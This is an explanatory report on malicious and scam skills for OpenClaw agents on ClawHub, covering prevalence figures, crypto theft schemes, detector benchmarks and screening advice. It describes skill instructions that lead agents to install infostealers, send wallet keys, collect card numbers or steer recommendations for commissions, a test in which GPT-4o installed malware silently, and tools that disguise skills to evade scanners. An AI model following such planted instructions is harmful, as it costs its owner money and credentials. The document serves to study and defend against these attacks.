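*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports that ClawHub classed 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious and 25,504 (38%) as suspicious in its public verdicts from 31 May. A language model reached these verdicts using the results of three scanners. The researchers, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are, because the labels they released were assigned automatically. The figures cover only skills that were still public.

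Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected the scanners' results for ClawHub three weeks later. Of the 61,990 skills on which all three scanners had given a verdict, at least one scanner flagged 39%, and all three flagged 0.7%. Flagged skills can therefore look common or rare in the same data, depending on how many scanners must agree.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the most recent count in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They scanned 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August. A language model read each skill in full and scored it for malicious intent, and about one in twenty scored high enough to count as suspicious or malicious. The researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand and do not report how many were false alarms. They also read 140 of the unflagged skills in full and found no threats, from which they calculate that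 the scan missed threats in at most about 2.1% of the unflagged skills. The true rate in their sample was therefore probably no higher than 7%, but it could be far below 5% if many of the flagged skills were false alarms.

The sample leaves out skills that nobody uses, and also the most popular ones, because others already watch those. It therefore describes only the moderately popular skills in the two repositories. It also can't show whether the problem got worse after May, because ClawHub's 0.3% counts only skills it called malicious, while the one-in-twenty figure includes suspicious ones.

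Some alarming figures concern honest authors' mistakes. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March for accidental flaws, deliberately excluding malware. Among the skills whose outside software they could check, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known security hole, but text from the agent could reach the hole in only 3.0% of those. They also confirmed 315 skills whose own code could let an attacker's text run commands on the user's computer. Such flaws can cost an owner money only if somebody else exploits them, so they don't belong in a count of scams.

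Even when the rate of malicious skills is low, the risk grows with the number of skills a person installs. Suppose the freelancer picks 20 skills at random. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, she has about a 6% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. If 5% are, her chance is 64%. In practice she would search by topic, so her risk would depend on how many of the skills on that topic are malicious.

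### The share that is about crypto

Bitdefender classed 54% of the malicious skills it found as crypto-related. Wallet trackers made up 14% of all malicious skills, tools for the betting market Polymarket 9.9%, tools for the Solana blockchain 9.3%, tools for the Phantom wallet 8.2%, and Ethereum and Bitcoin tools 5.2% together. Bitdefender does not itemise the rest of the crypto-related skills. The other 46% were disguised as social media tools (24%), updaters (17%) and productivity tools (5%).

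Under Koi's categories, the crypto share is a little under half. This only weakly confirms the other company's figure, because the two companies were largely counting the same uploads. The share also partly depends on how many copies of each template the main uploader made.

The 54% is easy to misread as the chance that a crypto skill is malicious. That chance also depends on how common crypto skills are in the whole repository, which Bitdefender did not report:

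chance that a crypto skill is malicious = (malicious share of all skills × crypto share of malicious skills) ÷ crypto share of all skills

At Bitdefender's rate of 17%, a hypothetical repository of 1,000 skills would contain 170 malicious ones, roughly 92 of them related to crypto. If crypto skills made up a fifth of the repository, 92 out of 200 would be malicious, or 46%. If they made up half, it would be 92 out of 500, or 18%, barely more than the rate for all skills. Both shares are invented for illustration. The result also depends heavily on the overall rate. If 1.9% of all skills were malicious instead of 17%, the percentages for crypto skills would fall to about 5% and 2%.

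Beurer-Kellner and colleagues checked which skills on ClawHub had direct access to money, meaning bank accounts, trading platforms or payment systems. They found such access in 8.7% of all skills and 10% of the confirmed malicious ones. About 2.2% of the skills with access to money were therefore malicious, barely more than the 1.9% rate for all skills.

Both this and Bitdefender's finding can be true, because a skill can be about crypto without being able to trade or pay. A fake wallet tracker only has to get the user to install an infostealer, which then steals the private key. An owner who suspected only skills that can move money would have missed nine in ten of the malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed.

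### Downloads, victims and losses

Download counts are the closest available measure of the number of victims, but a poor one. The main account on OpenSourceMalware's list had almost 7,000 downloads, about 20 per skill. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from another account that were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, about 240 per package.

There were fewer victims than downloads, because one person can download several copies and security researchers download skills in bulk to study them. In the ClawHavoc campaign, a computer was infected only if the user also followed the skill's instructions and installed another program. Some people presumably noticed something was wrong or never got round to installing it.

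Popular skills aren't necessarily safe. On 22 June, Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads across ClawHub's 65,175 skills. The median skill had 515 downloads, but 78% of skills had no stars or comments. The researchers treat downloads as a measure of attention, not use, so 240 downloads in ClawHub's first weeks don't clearly show that a scam succeeded.

Uploaders have also been able to fake a skill's popularity. According to Tencent, the security company Silverfort discovered a flaw in March that let anyone raise a skill's download count without logging in. Silverfort used it to push a test skill to the top of ClawHub's rankings. Tencent says OpenClaw agents that choose their own skills tend to pick the most downloaded ones, so a fake count can attract victims. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had earlier inflated the popularity of a skill with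 a harmless backdoor, and many users then downloaded it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much money thieves have stolen through scam skills. Tencent attributes 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to ClawHavoc, but gives no source for either number. The installation figure is hard to reconcile with the downloads that researchers recorded at the time, which were in the thousands or low tens of thousands for the accounts they examined. Koi, Bitdefender and OpenSourceMalware describe what the malware can steal, but do not report losses. Until somebody estimates the losses, the $2.3 million is best treated as a rumour. Investigators could make an estimate by tracing payments into the thieves' wallets, or by asking victims of crypto theft whether they had installed a skill.

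### Trading skills that promise false profits

A trading skill can be a scam without containing malware. It might place exactly the trades it describes but attract users with past returns that its author invented. Or it might have users buy a coin that the author already holds and wants to sell.

None of these studies tested whether trading skills earn what they promise, so there is no figure for how many fail to. The studies' methods would mostly miss these skills, because a scanner that looks for stolen passwords and suspicious downloads would not detect a losing strategy, and a 60-second test is too short to show whether a strategy makes money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flag skills that have access to money, but only as a reason for extra scrutiny.

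Koi's list includes 22 skills that offered to find the wallets of well-informed insiders and three that offered to find lost bitcoin. Koi counted them because they led users to malware, so a skill that made the same promises but installed nothing would probably have passed the audit. Researchers could look for such skills by collecting the profit claims in trading skills and testing the strategies with pretend money for several months. For now, a clean scan isn't evidence that a trading skill's advertised returns are real.

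## How scam skills take money and how to recognise one

Scam skills take money in two ways. Some put hostile code on the owner's computer, where it copies keys and passwords for a thief. Others contain only written instructions that lose the owner money when the agent follows them. Antivirus software can look for hostile code, but an instruction to recommend a particular broker contains no code to find.

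Two of the five schemes below, the fake setup step and the direct theft of wallet keys, depend on hostile code. The other three, which involve card details, commissions and a token launch, need no hostile code, and it is less clear that all of them are scams. ClawHub's automatic audit passed the commission skill and a later version of the skill that collected card details.

### A required download that steals passwords

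Suppose the freelancer searches ClawHub for a crypto trading skill and finds one with a long, professional page. Early fakes, from late January 2026, had 500 to 700 lines of documentation, according to OpenSourceMalware. In large warnings, the author told users that the skill would not work without a separate program called AuthTool, supposedly for logging in, and repeated this in the setup instructions, troubleshooting advice and summary.

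The ClawHavoc campaign used the same trick on a larger scale, under the heading "Prerequisites". Its skills held only directions to the malware, which was stored elsewhere. On Windows, users had to download an archive from GitHub and open it with a password printed next to the link. Koi explains that the password was meant to keep antivirus scanners from looking inside the archive. On a Mac, users had to copy a line of text from a website and paste it into Terminal, the program for typing commands. The line displayed an official-looking web address but fetched a program from the thieves' server.

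Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. When Trend Micro, another security company, ran a copy, a fake dialog box asked for the Mac's password and a second prompt asked for permission to control the file manager. The program then collected documents, private keys and saved passwords, and uploaded them in one compressed file. It can also take card numbers saved in browsers and files from well over 100 kinds of crypto wallet. Deleting the skill afterwards does not help, because the thief already has the keys.

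People who keep their keys on a hardware wallet, a small device that stays offline, are not entirely safe either. Trend Micro reports that the malware can install doctored versions of the companion apps for two popular brands, although this did not happen in its test. A doctored app could prompt the owner to type in their seed phrase.

The owner may never see the suspicious page, because the agent reads the skill for her. Someone who would never paste a stranger's command into Terminal might agree when her own assistant asks her to install a missing driver. Trend Micro tried the trick on two models. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Both models are now old, and Trend Micro does not say how many attempts it made.

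Taking a skill down doesn't end a campaign. One fake skill posed as ClawHub's own tool for managing skills and had 7,743 downloads before its removal on 3 February, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. Later that day, Snyk found a renamed version from the same uploader, which already had nearly 100 installations.

The trick was still in use on 17 May, when an account published two skills that posed as AI assistants for TradingView, a popular charting site. Unit 42 found the ClawHavoc setup step in both, almost unchanged. The agent had to visit a text-sharing page before the skill would work, and the directions there led to a different Mac infostealer on a new server. ClawHub's audit had passed one skill and reached no verdict on the other, although researchers had described the trick publicly in February.

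### Skills that steal the wallet key directly

A bot that bets on Polymarket needs a wallet's private key to authorise each bet, so users expect it to ask for one. Early in 2026, one account published a group of skills with names such as "polymarketbtc" and "polymarketbtcassistant". According to Unit 42, these skills sent users' private keys to a thief through Telegram.

Other skills stole credentials without asking the user for them. Bitdefender describes one that offered to "sync" key files in the background. It kept searching OpenClaw's folders for files containing private keys and sent their contents to the attacker. Koi found a skill that posed as a weather tool, read the agent's settings file, where users often store API keys, and sent the contents to an attacker.

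A tool that works can still be malicious. Koi found two Polymarket skills with what looked like a real market search. About 180 lines into the code, the author had hidden a command that gave him control of the user's computer whenever the user ran a search.

Thieves have used the same cover outside skill repositories. OSV's *MAL-2026-4209* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes nine Polymarket packages on npm, a site where programmers get ready-made code. The packages let users scan markets, get quotes and place trades, but they also sent users' private keys to the thief, despite a banner promising that the keys "stay encrypted". Two of the packages had names designed to come up when people build trading tools with AI. In July, another account published 25 crypto packages that sent users' wallet files to a Telegram bot upon installation,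 according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11115* (2026).

Honest trading bots also use Telegram to send their owners alerts, so finding it in a skill is weak evidence of a scam. The owner needs to know whose Telegram account receives the messages. In March, ClawHub's scanner rated a trading skill suspicious partly because its code contained somebody else's Telegram credentials (ClawHub, *Polymarket Bot*, 2026). The skill's author may have forgotten to remove their own credentials, but a user's messages could still have gone to a stranger.

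### Card details typed into a chat

The shopping skill "buy-anything" put card details at risk without any hostile code. In version 2.0.0, the user pasted an Amazon link into the chat, and the agent asked for her address, maximum price and full card details, including the security code. The skill instructed the agent to assure her that the payment company Stripe would replace the card number with a token and that the shopping service would never see it. The agent then placed the order through Rye, a company that turns product links into completed purchases, according to skills.sh's *Rye Universal Checkout*.

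Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reproduces the author's sample conversation. The user learns the total, $361.92 including a 4% service fee of $13.92, only after the agent has placed the order. The agent then offers to remember her details for next time. If she agrees, it would save her card number and security code in its memory.

The assurance about Stripe left out the language model. Snyk points out that the card number goes to the company that runs the model and stays in the agent's logs. If the agent also saves the number to memory, an infostealer or another skill may be able to read it. A thief could then shop with the card until the owner or the bank noticed. There appears to be no recorded theft from a buy-anything customer.

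*ClawdPwned* counted the skill as likely malicious. Snyk introduced it as one of a group of functional skills that were "not active malware", but later in the same article called them malicious. ClawHub's *Buy Anything* (2026) shows that by 10 May the skill's author had changed the design so that users typed their card number on a separate page and gave the agent only a payment token. ClawHub's audit found no malicious behaviour.

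A card thief would have had little reason to make that change, so the original design seems more likely to have been careless than malicious. But a real thief could copy the original conversation word for word, and the user could not tell the difference, so she should refuse to type a card number into a chat, whoever wrote the skill. The newer version has a milder problem. A later audit, ClawHub's *Buy Anything*, warned that ordinary words such as "buy" or "order" next to a shop link could start a purchase the user did not intend.

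### Advice that earns its author a commission

The skill "money-radar" offered to compare brokers, banks, crypto exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's server. Each product had a referral link, which pays a commission when someone signs up through it, and the author instructed the agent to always use those links. Unit 42 notes that he could change the list at any time without anyone updating the skill, and so promote whichever company paid best.

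The user keeps her passwords and keys, but she may lose money if the skill recommends the product that pays its author instead of the one that suits her. If the freelancer sends $10,000 abroad through a service that charges 1.5%, when another would have charged 0.5%, she loses $100 and probably never finds out. Unit 42 does not show that money-radar's products were worse than the alternatives.

Unit 42 treats the skill as an abuse of the agent's role as adviser. It adds that the skill author's web domain had appeared in earlier campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful text. ClawHub's audit had passed the skill on 1 May. ClawHub's *MoneyRadar* (2026) calls it a clear lookup tool for referral deals and considers its tracked links to be disclosed, but advises users to treat its recommendations as promotional.

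Comparison websites legally earn commissions too. The dispute is about who has to see the disclosure. Money-radar's author disclosed, in Chinese, that the links contained referral tracking, but he did so in the file that the agent reads, which a person asking for a good broker may never open. Unit 42 published no sample answer, so it isn't clear whether the agent mentioned the commission. If it didn't, Unit 42 has the better case, because a disclosure that only software reads doesn't help the person choosing a broker.

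ClawHub does not appear to object to commissions themselves. Its scanner rated a shopping skill suspicious because the skill sought access to calendars and browsers without explaining how it would handle the data, but found affiliate links consistent with the skill's purpose (ClawHub, *Clawringhouse*, 2026). In *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, however, Somalkar and Regalado (2026) of the security company Straiker count skills that insert referral codes for hidden commissions among financial scams.

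A skill's author can also steer an agent's recommendations without including a noticeable link. In *A Finger on the Scale*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) added plausible buying criteria and examples to a shopping skill to favour one sports brand. The agent chose that brand 81% of the time, up from about 37% with the original skill, and always picked a real product from the list. This was a laboratory test, but it suggests that a user could read all of such a skill and see only sensible shopping advice.

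### Pooling agents' money in a token launch

The skill "letssendit" invited agents to join the launch of new crypto tokens. Under the rules on ClawHub's *let's send it* page, 40 participants would each pay between 1.5 and 3 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for a total of 94 SOL. An escrow would hold the money until all 40 places were filled, and participants would get a refund otherwise. Buyers would receive their tokens gradually, so nobody could sell everything at once.

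Unit 42 describes a different scheme, in which the agents sent their SOL to the operator's own wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token for himself at the lowest price before giving any to them. The token then went on sale to the public, who could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for genuine demand, and the operator could sell as the price rose.

Buying first is profitable because each purchase on the launch site, Pump.fun, raises the price. In a simplified version, the first 1,000 coins cost 1 cent each, the next 1,000 cost 2 cents, and so on. The operator buys the first 1,000 for $10, and others buy the next 9,000 for $540. He then sells his coins back at 10 cents each and receives $100. The others could now sell theirs for only $450, so his $90 profit comes from their loss.

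There is little evidence that anyone lost money this way. Unit 42 gives no figures for victims or losses. ClawHub's page showed about 1,400 downloads but only one installation, and each launch needed 40 participants. Agents could perhaps have joined without installing the skill from ClawHub, so a launch may still have taken place.

The conflict over who held the money matters more. Participants can check the rules before they pay if a public program on the blockchain holds the money and enforces refunds, but if it sits in the operator's own wallet, they have to trust the operator to refund them. ClawHub's scanner rated the skill suspicious and advised users to examine the escrow themselves and to use a wallet with very little in it.

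Somalkar and Regalado found a cruder token scheme in February. Its skill, "bob-p2p-beta", was presented as a marketplace for online services. It directed agents to buy the author's own token, send all payments through his servers, and store the owner's private key in an unprotected file. An account posing as an AI agent promoted the skill on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The tokens were worth only about $2,400 in total, so the exposed key was probably the greater danger. ClawHub's *Bob P2P* adds that the skill could make payments with no clearly documented spending limit or request for confirmation.

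### Harm without malicious code

In the commission and token schemes, the agent follows the skill author's instructions exactly. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) explains that when an attack works through instructions, the operating system never runs a malicious program. The agent causes the harm by following the instructions.

Each step in a scam can be ordinary. Money-radar's agent downloaded a list, as a weather skill might, and letssendit's agent made a payment, as an invoice skill would. Those steps were suspect because of who stood to gain and what the owner knew. A program that searches for known malware can't determine either. Looking for commands hidden in the text isn't enough either, because a skill is supposed to consist of commands.

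In the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, about 84% of the harmful features were in written instructions and documentation, and only 8.5% were in program code. Written instructions can still introduce malware. A quarter of all the harmful features were ways of downloading and running outside code, and one sentence in a setup guide is enough for that. Nearly three-quarters of the skills also had undisclosed features, so it is worth comparing a skill's description with what its instructions make the agent do.

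### Why thieves target traders

Traders often keep valuable keys in files that any program on the computer can read. Bitdefender found that some Solana skills rely on a file that stores the wallet's private key as a plain list of numbers. Skills for the exchange Binance often keep API keys in the computer's settings, and sometimes include them in commands, which the computer may save in its history. A thief can use a stolen key immediately, and crypto transfers usually can't be reversed.

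Trading also makes a strange request seem normal. Someone setting up a trading bot expects to connect accounts, enter keys and prove who she is, so a program called AuthTool sounds plausible. The hope of profit probably helps the scam too, because a user who believes a skill will show her what insiders are buying has a reason to hurry and to put up with an awkward installation. This explanation is based on what the fake skills offered, since none of the researchers interviewed victims.

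*MalSkillBench* (2026) is a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners. In its real-world sample, 247 skills (35%) came from a single campaign against crypto owners, and 78% of those came from one account. Over half of the campaign's skills took keys or credentials directly. People who don't trade can also lose a crypto wallet if they install a fake video tool or updater on the computer where they keep it.

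### Warning signs

A locked archive or a request for the computer's password is reason enough to reject a skill. The other signs below also appear in legitimate skills, but they warrant a closer look. They are easiest to find in the skill's file, because the agent may carry out a setup step without showing it to the owner.

| Warning sign | Scheme it points to | When it may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
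| The skill needs a program from elsewhere, especially in a password-protected archive | Fake prerequisite | Some skills do need other software, which the user can get from its maker's own site |
| Setup involves pasting a line into Terminal or entering the computer's password | Fake prerequisite | Programmers often install software by command, but a skill that shows prices has no need of the password |
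| Urgent warnings about a "required" tool appear again and again | Fake prerequisite | An honest author may stress a requirement, but has little reason to keep repeating it |
| The name is a near copy of a known tool's, or the author's account is new | Fake prerequisite | Every honest author starts with a new account |
| The skill asks for a private key or seed phrase, or offers to "sync" key files | Key theft | A trading bot may need a key, but a new wallet with a small balance will do |
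| Messages go to a Telegram account that is not the owner's | Key theft | The author may have left his own details in by mistake |
| The agent asks for a full card number in the chat or offers to remember it | Card collection | The author may be careless, but the card is still at risk |
| Recommendations come from the author's server, with links the agent must use | Commission | Rates change daily, so fetching a list is normal if the agent tells the user who pays for the links |
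| The agent must buy the author's token or pay into a shared pool | Token scheme | Independent reviewers have confirmed that the operator cannot touch the pool |

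## Screening a skill before it is installed

ClawHub now runs several automatic checks on every skill and shows the result on the skill's page. These checks are good at finding familiar malware but less reliable against skills that try to steal a wallet key directly or whose instructions cause the harm. Most people who download a skill assume that the repository has already looked for the warning signs, but a skill that passes still needs further screening.

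### What ClawHub checks

At first anyone could publish on ClawHub, and nobody vetted the skills. In early February 2026 the site began sending them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported that the change followed news that hundreds of malicious skills had circulated undetected.

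According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model describes what the code does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw warned that the scans may not catch harmful instructions written in plain language.

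ClawHub's own audit system, ClawScan, was meant to fill that gap. It also dates from after the February reports, and began as an AI agent told to look for risks specific to agents. On 1 June, ClawHub announced it would also use SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that checks for hidden instructions and behaviour that doesn't match a skill's description. According to OpenClaw, a language model now classifies each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code, along with the publisher's record. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and can't block a skill by themselves.

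ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent, which is also advisory. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that each skill gets two labels. The audit status indicates how users should react to the result, while the risk level describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A legitimate trading skill might pass the audit with a high risk level because it can spend money.

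In the ClawHub data from 31 May, Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills flagged by any scanner were flagged by only one of the three. They argue that the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150. SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 and flagged all 14, so comparing the two counts is unfair to it.

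### Five harmful skills that stayed available

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five harmful skills that users could still download.

| Skill | Harm | ClawHub's audit |
|---|---|---|
| TradingView assistant for Mac | Infostealer | Pass |
| TradingView indicator assistant | Infostealer | No verdict |
| OmniCog | Infostealer | Pass from VirusTotal; ClawScan's result changed or was pending |
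| money-radar | Recommendations that earn its author commissions | Pass |
| letssendit | Pooled money for a token launch | No separate verdict reported |

OmniCog, a skill that offered to connect an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify, installed Atomic Stealer from a server that researchers had linked to earlier scam skills. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. One of its text files held 22 megabytes of mostly meaningless characters, and many scanners skip files that large. A person would have noticed something odd straight away, since a typical clean skill's instructions run to about 4,000 characters.

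ClawHub's audit had reached no verdict on one of the TradingView skills, so Unit 42's conclusion that all five skills passed the existing detection tools is slightly too strong. The findings do show that a malicious skill could pass these tools, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't work out what share of malicious skills gets through. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

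### Three ways to screen a skill

The simplest method is to compare a skill's files with known malware and with a list of suspicious features, such as commands that download and run a program. This takes seconds and gives the same result every time, but it misses new wording and new code, and it works poorly when the evidence is spread across several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill in which each file looks fairly ordinary by itself. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's passwords to the bundle, and a script uploads it.

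A language model can read all the files together and judge whether a skill's actions fit its stated purpose. This catches more malicious skills but also flags many legitimate ones, because they also run commands and use secret keys. Text inside a skill can also mislead the model, much as it might mislead the owner's agent.

The third method, which Liu and colleagues used, is to run the skill in isolation with decoy passwords and keys. Rewording a skill doesn't help its author avoid detection here, because the stolen key still has to leave the computer. But the test only catches what the skill does during the run. A skill may do nothing until it finds a live exchange account, or it may detect that it is being tested. The agent running the test may also refuse a harmful instruction that another agent would follow.

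### How detectors perform in tests

*MalSkillBench*, the broadest comparison, uses 703 malicious skills found in the real world, 3,214 generated ones that each did harm when an agent ran them, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. Its harmless group consists of 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
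| Sentry, full version | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, patterns only | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% |

No detector in the table catches most malicious skills without flagging harmless ones. VirusTotal's 0.1% false-positive rate is artificially low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

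VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills. Most of those skills used the fake required download, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the ones that delivered malware. But it caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Direct credential theft is a risk for anyone with a crypto wallet, so VirusTotal's good record against past attacks is less reassuring than it looks.

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score a skill's main instruction file. It caught 95.6% of malicious skills from attack families it hadn't seen in training, while flagging 3.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers lowered the threshold to catch 99%, it flagged 20% to 25% of the harmless skills. On skills from unfamiliar sources, catching 99% meant flagging about half of them.

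One of those unfamiliar sources contained 90 harmless skills and 90 malicious ones built from the same template, with only the commands changed. For example, a harmless skill might check free disk space where the malicious version deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180, so it was evidently responding to the style of the text rather than to what the commands did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model not specially trained for the task, flagged none of the harmless 90.

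GPT-5.5 caught 72% of malicious skills in the main test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, for less than a cent per skill. It caught only 43% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources. This makes a general chatbot a useful second check for an individual owner. Its warnings are worth taking seriously, but the owner can't rely on a skill being safe just because the chatbot didn't flag it.

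People who don't want to send files to an outside company could screen skills with a small model on their own computer. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) describes a system that first uses ordinary software to collect suspicious passages, so the model has less to read. On *MalSkillBench*, the system scored 0.905 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its score fell to 0.807 on real-world skills that researchers had confirmed as malicious by running them. Screening took under 30 seconds per skill.

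### Searches of whole repositories

A detector that does well on a prepared collection may do worse in a real repository, where malicious skills are rare. Wang and colleagues tested their detector, MalSkills, in both settings. It maps a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or contacting a server, and traces whether data flows from one to another. A language model then evaluates the map. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and flagged 5 harmless ones.

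They then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven repositories. It flagged 620, and reviewers manually confirmed that 400 of those were malicious. Of the 400, 262 came from three repositories that claim to run security checks (ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory). The researchers say nobody had reported these 262 before. ClawHub had 230 of them, but some may have no longer been on the site, because the sample drew partly on an archive of everything ever published there.

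About 95% of MalSkills' alarms were correct in the test set, but only 65% were correct in the repositories. MalSkills flagged 5% of harmless skills in the test set. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the repositories, but it raised 220. The rate may have been higher in the test set because its popular skills do more than typical ones, which makes them harder to recognize as harmless.

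Etteib and colleagues tried to make scanning large numbers of skills cheaper. Their software runs a small language model on each skill and measures how much attention, an internal weighting, the model gives each passage. A stronger model then reviews the skill's five highest-scoring passages. The researchers reasoned that an agent will follow an instruction only if it attracts the model's attention. Scanning 134,934 skills from three repositories this way cost about $34, compared with $76 for having the stronger model read every skill in full.

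Two experienced reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security-testing tools that could be misused, called 27 false alarms, and could not agree on the remaining 121. The researchers report that 83% of alarms were correct, but this figure excludes both the disputed skills and the security tools. Only 36% of all the flagged skills were confirmed as malicious. An automatic label is unlikely to settle the third of cases on which the reviewers disagreed.

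On a sample of 65 of the malicious skills, the new detector caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. The researchers' own methods had flagged every skill in the sample, which strongly favored the new detector. SkillSpector also did poorly in Huang and colleagues' main test, catching 10.5% of malicious skills. They used it as a pattern scanner, whereas ClawHub's version also has a language model read the skill, so ClawHub may get better results.

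### When scammers adapt

In all these tests, most of the skills' writers had not tried to beat a particular scanner. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and disguised them with SkillCloak, a tool that changes how a skill looks without changing the harm it does. With the stronger of the tool's two methods, over 90% of the disguised skills got past each of eight scanners.

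The same researchers built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in isolation and tracks whether sensitive data reaches an outside address. It caught 97% of malicious skills in a prepared test set, disguised or not, and 87% of real ones. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the real skills before they were disguised and about 10% afterwards. Other researchers might get different results, since *MalSkillBench* reports a far lower score for Cisco's pattern search on largely the same real skills. The fall from 98.6% to about 10% is more reliable because one team measured both figures with the same settings.

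SkillDetonate wrongly flagged 2% of harmless skills, but that was only three alarms from 150 versions of 50 skills, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 5%. The researchers also left out 81 real skills whose harm they couldn't reproduce on Linux, so the 87% detection rate is weak evidence of how well it catches malware made only for Macs. Most of the misses happened because the testing agent read a harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. A skill like money-radar would presumably pass as well, because it steals no data.

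### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good detector can flag more harmless skills than malicious ones. Suppose a repository has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 97 malicious skills and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 295 flagged skills are malicious.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are. If 0.3% of skills were malicious, as in ClawHub's own count, about 13% of alarms would be correct. If 17% were malicious, as Bitdefender estimated for early February, 91% would be. The detector's false-alarm rate matters even more. A detector with the Sentry scanner's rates would catch 98 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, and people would soon ignore it.

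For a person choosing one skill, a false alarm matters little because she can usually pick another. She has more reason to worry about the skills that pass. With the first detector, 3 of the 9,705 skills that pass are malicious, or about 1 in 3,200, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. But if scammers learn to disguise their skills and the detector catches only 10 of the 100 malicious ones, the chance that a passed skill is malicious is 0.9%, barely lower than the 1% before the scan.

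### What an owner can check herself

It makes sense to start with the checks that don't require running anything. The freelancer could screen a trading skill in this order:

1. **The publisher.** She should find out who wrote the skill and whether the same person or company maintains it elsewhere. ClawHub's Skill Card, a summary page added in June, gives the publisher and origin as ClawHub has verified them. A good reputation doesn't settle the matter. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub rated suspicious because it could also take commands through a poorly disclosed Telegram connection.
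2. **The source files.** Unit 42 recommends reading every file line by line. Someone who can't read code can still read the instructions and give the whole folder to a chatbot that has no access to her accounts or computer. More technical users can run several scanners on their own machine with OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a free version of ClawHub's tool.
3. **The network connections.** She should list each outside address in the files and ask why the skill needs it. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that sent all its requests through a server its author had chosen. Whoever controlled the server could see the user's portfolio details and alter the prices that came back. The whole scheme took one line of settings.
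4. **A trial without real keys.** She can run the skill on a spare or virtual computer that has never held her wallet, with a practice trading account if the exchange offers one. She should have it do the jobs she actually wants done, since some malicious code runs only when the user asks for a particular task. A decoy wallet should hold a few dollars, because a thief has no reason to touch an empty one.

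A few days of testing without problems doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because a thief might wait for a larger balance. When the user moves to a real account, the skill should get a key that cannot withdraw money, and the account should hold only a small balance. The user also needs to repeat the checks whenever the skill is updated. For a simple job, such as checking a price each morning, the user could avoid most of this work by asking the agent to write the instructions itself.

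### Proposals for repositories

Few owners will do all of that for every skill, so what repositories do matters a lot. ClawHub has at least partly adopted some of the common proposals.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status at ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | The author states what the skill needs to access | Partly in use: ClawHub compares declared permissions with the skill's content |
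| Publisher verification | Users know who is responsible for a skill | Partly in use: the Skill Card gives a verified publisher and origin |
| Signed packages | Users can tell whether anyone has changed the files since the publisher signed them | Proposed, but not in use at the end of May |
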